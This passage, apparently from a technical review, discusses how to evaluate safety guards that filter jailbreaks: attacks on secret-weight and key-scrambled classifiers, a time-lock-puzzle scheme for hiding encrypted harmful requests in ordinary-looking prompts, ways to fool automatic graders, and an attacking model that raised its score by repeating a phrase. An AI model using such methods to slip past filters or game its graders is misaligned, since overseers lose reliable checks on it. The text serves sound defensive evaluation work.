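The success of an attack prepared on a copy of the guard depends on what the defender has kept secret. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defender may rely on the secrecy of a key that is easy to replace, but not on the secrecy of an unpublished design.

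In *Blind Pre-Processing* (2018), Rakin, He and colleagues confused the two. They accepted that attackers could get around obfuscated gradients and proposed hiding the input transformation instead. The attacker would have the network's weights but no access to the transformation, which would run on a circuit protected by a hardware key with about 9 × 10⁷⁷ possible values. Against an attacker with this limited access, accuracy on MNIST rose from 0% to 98.29% without adversarial training.

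But the key protects the circuit, and the paper describes the transformation, which includes a standard mathematical function and rounding to 15 levels. An attacker who has read the paper can build a copy of the transformation without the key. Rakin and colleagues also asked future attackers to succeed without approximating the hidden step, but real attackers don't have to accept that restriction.

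Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, tested several kinds of secret on a real system. Gmail used Magika, an openly available neural network, to identify each attachment's file type and send it to a malware scanner for that type. If Magika gets the type wrong, the wrong scanner may check the file and miss the malware. The researchers, who worked with Google, could fool Magika on 90% of files by changing five bytes, or 13 if the file still had to open properly. They also got a malicious PDF through Gmail, but had to remove its file extension first.

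They then gave the private version of Magika various secrets and attacked it using substitute models that they had trained themselves.

| What the defender kept secret | What the attacker used | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The real model | 90% with 5 bytes changed |
| The weights of a retrained model | One substitute | 35% with 10 bytes changed |
| Which parts of the file the model reads | Many substitutes, each reading different parts | Above 90% |
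| An encryption key | 512 substitutes with different keys | 20% with 50 bytes changed |

A company can replace a model's weights like a key, but networks trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. Attacks therefore carried over to the retrained model, and training more substitute models made these attacks almost as effective as attacks built on the real model. The choice of which bytes to read was also a weak secret, because there were few enough plausible choices for an attacker to cover. An attacker could narrow them down further by sending test files and watching the results.

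The last defense scrambles the input with a secret key before the model sees it, using AES, a standard encryption method that substitutes and mixes bytes in several rounds. One round is enough to spread a small change over several bytes in a way that depends on the key. The model learns to recognize file types from the scrambled data. An attacker's substitute model with a different key learns from differently scrambled data, so attacks on it seldom work on the original model. Google put this version into Gmail, and the scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file.

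The improvement from 90% to 20% overstates the effect of the key, because the first figure is for an attacker who had the real model. One round of AES would be far too weak to protect a message, but it works here because the attacker never sees the scrambled bytes. More rounds made the model much less accurate. Someone who obtains the key and the model can still attack the model directly, and an attacker who can query the real system does better than one who relies on substitutes.

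Language-model guards probably can't use the same method of scrambling inputs with a secret key. Nasr and colleagues suspect that it works because file types differ so much, and that it would reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. A guard has to understand what a text means, and scrambling the text makes most of what a language model has learned about meaning unusable. A key also has to protect the right thing, since attackers defeated Data Sentinel, a prompt-injection defense that relied on a secret key.

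Secrecy therefore helps the defender only modestly. Hiding a guard's weights makes an attack harder to prepare, but an attacker may be able to train a similar guard, so secret weights don't protect a guard the way a secret key protects a cipher.

### Detecting attacks is nearly as hard as resisting them

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an adversarial example and labeling it correctly are closely related tasks. Many designers had expected detection to be easier.

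Suppose a detector labels a clean picture x correctly and, for every picture within a distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects it. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that never rejects anything and resists changes of up to ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the incoming picture x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and return that picture's label.

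If an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, the search must find something, because x itself is within range and the detector accepts it. Any picture x′ that the search finds satisfies

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

where d is the distance. The detector is reliable within ε of x, so the label is correct.

The search would take far too long in practice, but the result is a useful check on claims about detectors. A detector with 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would imply a slow classifier with 90% at 4/255. At the time, the best classifier trained without extra data reached about 79%. Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them, including feature squeezing, implied a classifier much better than any known. Most of their designers had tested only against fixed attacks.

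The theorem doesn't prove that those 12 claims were false. A slow classifier might do better than a fast one, although Tramèr argues that a lack of training data limits robustness more than a lack of computation. Proven results fit his view. The best certified classifier he considered had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255.

The proof needs a measure of distance in which two steps can't take you farther than their combined length. Jailbreakers don't have to stay within any distance of an original text, so the theorem gives no numerical limit for guards. A guard that only allows or blocks requests also has no separate option to reject, because "block" is one of its two labels. The result mainly removes one reason for optimism about guards, the belief that spotting an attack is much easier than resisting one.

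### Filters weaker than the model they guard

A guard has to use little compute, so it is usually a much smaller model than the one it protects. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no such guard can work.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but nobody can solve without a long calculation. The best-known version asks for

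r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n, which is the product of two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can use a shortcut. If t is a billion and n is about 600 digits long, the shortcut takes a few thousand multiplications. Everyone else, as far as anyone knows, has to do a billion squarings one after another.

The construction hides a harmful request inside an innocent one:

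1. A program that writes ordinary prompts makes many random choices between equally suitable words. The attacker replaces those random choices with an encrypted request and a puzzle whose solution unlocks it.
2. The resulting prompt reads like any other, because the encrypted data looks random.
3. The model works out the choices from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and follows it.
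4. The filter has too little time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter's designer can query the model but can't look inside it. If the attacker and the model also share a secret key, no practical filter works, even one slower than the model. A related theorem covers filters that purify prompts by rewriting them, as long as the hidden message survives the rewriting.

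The theorem's most important assumption is that someone has built the model to decode such messages. It shows that no filtering method works for every possible model, but it doesn't show that filters must fail for Claude or GPT. Ball's team go further and conclude that external filters cannot make a system safe. They point out that flaws that first seemed artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum program in 2016. That is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it isn't evidence that current models contain such a mechanism.

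A milder form of the problem exists because Anthropic built the larger classifier in its two-stage guard from Haiku 4.5, which cannot read some ciphers that Opus 4.5 can. But a guard can block a message for looking like a cipher without decoding it, and most of the ciphers in Zhu's tests rarely got past Anthropic's classifier. The prompts in the theorem are more dangerous because they look completely ordinary.

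Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on filters that check a model's answers, which holds even if the filter is slower than the model. Here they assume that the harm in an answer is hard to recognize, as in their example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The result is less relevant to instructions for weapons, because an expert can usually recognize them and the attacker has to be able to understand them.

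The probe in Anthropic's newest guard reads the protected model's internal activity, so the assumption that the filter can't look inside the model doesn't apply to it. If the model decoded a hidden request, the decoded version might appear in that activity, and the probe could detect it without doing the decoding itself. The theorem allows for this but doesn't guarantee that a simple probe would detect the request.

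## What a convincing test of a guard must report

A good test of a guard can show how hard attackers tried and what they obtained, but no test can prove that the guard will stop every attack. Researchers who broke the early image defenses published advice on testing in 2018 and 2019, and some of them applied the same lessons to language models in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute has also published advice for companies deciding whether their safeguards are ready for release.

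### A claim that a test could refute

Athalye and colleagues ask designers to make specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy under changes of up to 0.031 by an attacker with full white-box access. A claim about a guard should specify the attacker's effort instead of the size of the change, because a jailbreak can be any length. For example, a company might make two claims that testing could disprove. The first is that attackers who know the design but cannot see the guard's scores will each need over 200 hours to get useful answers to six of ten dangerous questions. The second is that the guard blocks at most one harmless exchange in 2,000.

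The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers off the system and those that keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, and have outsiders collect or check some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
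5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

These steps clarify what a company is claiming, but they do not guarantee a demanding test. The institute accepts tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, so a company could follow all five steps and still rely heavily on static attacks.

A test result applies only to the version of a defense that testers attacked. Athalye's team recommends running a new adaptive attack whenever designers change a defense after testing it.

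### Eight mistakes and how to catch them

Some designers still rely on fixed tests. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) compares its guard with others on public benchmarks, using one threshold for prompts and another for answers. Zhang and colleagues went further by testing SelfGrader against attacks that used the guard's feedback. But these attacks were mostly published methods, and Tramèr's study of thirteen defenses found that reused attacks often miss a new defense's weaknesses.

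The table compares mistakes in image tests with current practice for guards.

| Mistake | Image case | Guard tests | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks | Das and colleagues computed attacks on a classifier without its JPEG defense | Mixed. The *YuFeng-XGuard* tests repeat it; Anthropic's bounty programs avoid it | Attack the finished guard with knowledge of its design |
| Capped attacker effort | Xie and colleagues attacked 21 of 12,528 random patterns; a broader attack cut accuracy from 32.8% to 0% | Often repeated. Luo and Han allowed 5 to 80 queries per goal | Double the effort until success stops rising |
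| One random draw | The designers of stochastic activation pruning used gradients from single random runs | Partly repeated. Nasr and colleagues ran their evolutionary search once per scenario | Repeat the search, and resubmit each finished prompt |
| Reliance on secrecy | Guo and colleagues' attacker did not know about the transformation | Mixed. Anthropic described its design to participants; Nasr's contestants did not know whether a defense was present | Tell testers the design, and list what stays secret |
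| Stacked weak parts | Warren He's team fooled three combined detectors with an imperceptible change | Mixed. Luo and Han designed no new attacks for their combinations; Anthropic's participants attacked the whole system | Attack the whole system, then remove one part at a time |
| Averaging over attacks | Feature squeezing caught 85% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, but only 21% of those from FGSM | Repeated in Anthropic's 2025 static test, which combined 5,681 attempts into one headline rate | For each request, count a failure if any attack succeeds |
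| Unreliable automatic grader | No close equivalent, because testers know the true label. The nearest is an attack that raised the wrong detector's score | Often repeated. Nasr's team avoided it by checking their successful attacks by hand | Compare the grader with people, then try to fool it |
| Unreported cost to harmless users | Attacks on networks given very noisy pictures never succeeded, but clean accuracy was only about 12% | Mixed. Anthropic reported refusal rates for its 2026 guards. It disclosed too little to judge the trade-off in Fable 5's August update | Report attack success and false positives for the same version |

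Outsiders cannot fill in the third column at all for some companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for listing only "potential" tests of its safeguards and describing them in general terms.

Averaging over attacks can hide a complete failure. Suppose ten jailbreaks each work on a different tenth of a set of harmful requests. The average success rate is 10%, and so is the rate for the best single jailbreak, but someone who tries all ten gets every request answered. Both Athalye's team and Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each input. If s(x, a) is 1 when attack a succeeds on request x and 0 when it fails, that gives

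mean over x of [ max over a of s(x, a) ].

For a universal jailbreak, the relevant figure is instead

max over a of [ mean over x of s(x, a) ],

because the attacker wants one method that works on most requests. In the example, the two formulas give 100% and 10%. A guard's designers should report both, since some attackers need only one answer and others need many.

### Signs that the attack is at fault

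The warning signs of obfuscated gradients in image tests all involve an attack that does worse than one it should at least match. Testers can make similar comparisons for guards, even when an attack does not use gradients:

- A search should do at least as well as the fixed prompts it starts from. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- Attackers with more information should do at least as well as equally skilled attackers with less, because they can always ignore the extra information.
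- Success should rise, or at least not fall, as the threshold for blocking becomes looser. Once the guard blocks nothing, attacks should succeed as often as they do on the unguarded model.
- Success should rise with attacker effort and eventually level off.
- Random changes to a prompt should not regularly find jailbreaks that a careful search misses.

In Nasr's study, the fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a guard, and PromptGuard seemed to help attackers in the contest. Both results would fail these checks because neither could show what a guard added.

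A success rate that has leveled off can also mislead. Carlini's team suggests doubling the number of attack steps to see whether more attacks succeed. Nasr's evolutionary search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 queries, but results varied widely between runs. Some searches may have become stuck, so testers should add restarts as well as queries.

When a new attack fails against a guard, testers should run it on a guard they know to be weak before treating the failure as evidence that the first guard works. If the attack fails there too, it is probably faulty. Carlini's team warn that even a completely ineffective defense might pass every item on their checklist, so testers still have to think about how each defense could fail.

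### Checking the grader

When thousands of answers get past a guard, testers usually use another model to decide which ones are harmful. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four such graders with human labels on 596 answers. Precision is the share of answers flagged by the grader that people also considered harmful, and recall is the share of harmful answers that the grader flagged. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the human labels.

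| Grader | Precision | Recall | Attack success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier, trained for grading | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers could therefore support a reported success rate of anywhere from 3% to 53%. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. That corrects the trained classifier's figure to 44%, but hardly changes the 8%, because that grader's main fault is missing harmful answers. A fuller correction is

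true rate = reported rate × precision / recall.

This calculation gives about 45% for every grader, but only because it uses precision and recall measured on those same answers. A new attack may change both, so testers need human labels on a sample from their own test.

Graders are also easy to fool. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer made the three general-purpose graders reverse between 39% and 88% of their correct "harmful" verdicts. A model that apologized and then gave the dangerous instructions could count as safe. The added sentence almost never changed the trained classifier's verdict, but a white-box GCG attack fooled it on 21 of 30 answers. The general-purpose graders were small and used a single set of instructions, so larger ones may do better.

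Graders can also make attacks look more successful than they are. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) had people label 6,642 answers that one automatic grader had flagged as harmful, and the people agreed on only 1,437. On a balanced sample of these answers, four other graders did only slightly better than chance. Using only flagged answers makes graders look worse than they would on all answers, because it leaves out most of the obvious refusals, but flagged answers determine the reported success rate.

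A grader's false positives matter more as the number of attempts grows. One attack in the study, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly different versions of a prompt. A grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 harmless answers. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack before Schwinn and colleagues corrected for such errors and the least successful afterward. Using several graders did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes.

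An attacking model can also learn to exploit the scoring. While attacking StruQ, Nasr's reinforcement-learning attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, since language models tend to echo repeated text. The higher score showed nothing useful about the defense, so people need to read at least a sample of the supposed successes and failures.

### What zero successes can prove

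Suppose a guard blocks all of 1,000 attempts. If each attempt has the same independent chance p of success, the probability of seeing no successes is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. The largest p that is still consistent with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If 1,000 attempts against a guard all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made another 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. After n failed attempts with no successes, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is roughly 3/n, so a claim that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds needs about three million failed attempts.

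Even this calculation overstates the guard's strength, because adaptive attempts are not independent. An attacker learns from each failure, and may have almost no chance of success until a long search finds an approach that works nearly every time. A thousand failures early in the search are therefore little evidence that the attacker will not eventually succeed.

Counting separate searches is more realistic than counting attempts. If ten people each make 100 attempts and all fail, the test contains ten searches, not 1,000 independent trials. The same formula with n = 10 gives an upper limit of 26% for the chance that another person of similar skill, making a similar effort, would succeed. If the participants shared ideas, even ten may overstate the number of independent searches.

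The attackers' skill and tools matter as well. Anthropic's bounty participants found no universal jailbreak of its two-stage cascade in 569,000 queries. If those queries were independent, the chance of finding one would be at most about one in 190,000 per query. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that outside experts found universal jailbreaks, so this limit applied only to attackers like those in the program.

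### Five thousand false flags

Anthropic estimated the refusal rate of its newest classifiers by running them on real traffic without letting them block anything. They flagged 0.05% of it. Even if every one of those flags were a mistake, that would be a low false-positive rate, but on ten million exchanges it would mean

10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000 false flags.

If the same traffic contained ten real attempts to get help with a weapon and the guard caught all ten, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Ten is only an illustrative number, but the number of false flags hardly depends on it. A single flag is therefore very weak evidence that a user is dangerous. At five minutes per flag, a reviewer would need over 400 hours to check them all.

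Looking for repeated flags on the same user helps. If those ten million exchanges came from 100,000 harmless users with 100 exchanges each, and the false flags were spread at random, only about 120 users would receive two or more. But false flags would probably fall mostly on people such as virologists, whose work resembles what the guard is meant to catch. A company should therefore report how false flags are distributed among users as well as the overall rate.

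An acceptable false-positive rate depends on how much harm a missed attack would do. Carlini's team note that if attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm, any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs may be too much. Flagging some harmless requests is easier to justify for a guard against weapons. The team suggest showing this trade-off with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve for defenses that reject inputs. For a guard, the curve would plot the share of attacks caught against the share of harmless traffic flagged at each threshold. Testers should search for new attacks at several thresholds, because prompts designed to beat one threshold may not be the best attacks on another.

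Tests on ordinary traffic also cannot show whether someone could cause false flags on purpose. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) describes such an attack on guards that check images. Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of the harmless test images in their original form. After an attacker changed each pixel value by at most 8/255, it flagged 77% to 99% of them, depending on the test conditions. An attacker could use this to make a service reject other people's harmless content.

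### Paying for adaptive tests

Adaptive testing takes skilled people and a lot of time, and a small research group cannot match a company's bounty program. But designers can make testing much less work for others. According to Carlini's team, Athalye's group spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 image defenses as testing them. Working code and trained models would have saved most of the rebuilding work. Nasr's team recommends that academic researchers spend some time trying to break their own defense by hand, then make it easy for others to try.

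Companies can also test some safeguards separately. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which attackers keep their accounts but receive a time penalty whenever the company would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account. Suppose an attacker needs 40 hours to get six questions answered and would have lost five accounts. If replacing an account takes three hours, the estimated total is 55 hours.

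The result is a curve for each attacker that shows how many harmful requests they had fulfilled after a given time. Clymer and colleagues then estimate how many people would be willing to spend that long, and how much the answers would improve their chances of causing harm. This connects a guard's test results to a decision about release. However, the estimate depends on expert judgments about rare and secretive attackers, and those judgments are much harder to check than the curves.

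Testing defenses separately works better for account bans than for classifiers that judge the same text. A ban mainly makes an attack take longer, so it is reasonable to add up the hours from each test. Two classifiers may share a weakness, so only an attack on the combined system can show whether one prompt gets past both.

A company that can run only a small test can still report it honestly by making a narrower claim. Fifty hours of skilled attacks can support a claim about attackers who spend fifty hours, but not about attackers who spend a thousand. Clymer's team also propose that testing continue after release, with attackers watching social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. The company would have to fix the guard or restrict access before its estimate of the risk passed a limit set in advance.

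### What to publish and what to hold back

Publishing the details of a test can help attackers. Nasr's team acknowledge that people could misuse their automated attack, but argue that withholding it would be more dangerous because developers would keep releasing weak defenses that appeared strong. Their argument is convincing for research prototypes but weaker for a working jailbreak of a guard that protects information about weapons, since anyone could use the jailbreak until the company fixed it.

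Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses in their study before publishing their attacks. The same practice can give a company time to repair a guard, although it cannot remove weaknesses that come from the guard's basic design.

If a company keeps everything about its tests secret, outsiders cannot tell a strong guard from a poorly tested one. Most of what they need to know would help an attacker very little. This includes the claim being tested, what the testers knew, how many people tried and for how long, the number of successes, the false-positive rate and the grader's error rates. A company can publish all of this while withholding working jailbreaks, the harmful questions and detailed answers.

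*Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) explains that the guard company TypeSafe has a public guide giving the exact questions its recommended guard uses to check each input and the thresholds for blocking. Independent researchers can therefore test the recommended setup, but attackers can also practice on it. TypeSafe also lists nine known ways its model can fail, including that hostile text can change its answers, but does not say how often any of them happens, which its customers need to know.

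The AI Security Institute suggests showing the full evidence to outside reviewers and releasing a redacted version to the public when some details are too sensitive to publish. Readers then have to rely on the reviewers, so the public version should identify them and describe what access they had and whether the company could remove any of their findings.
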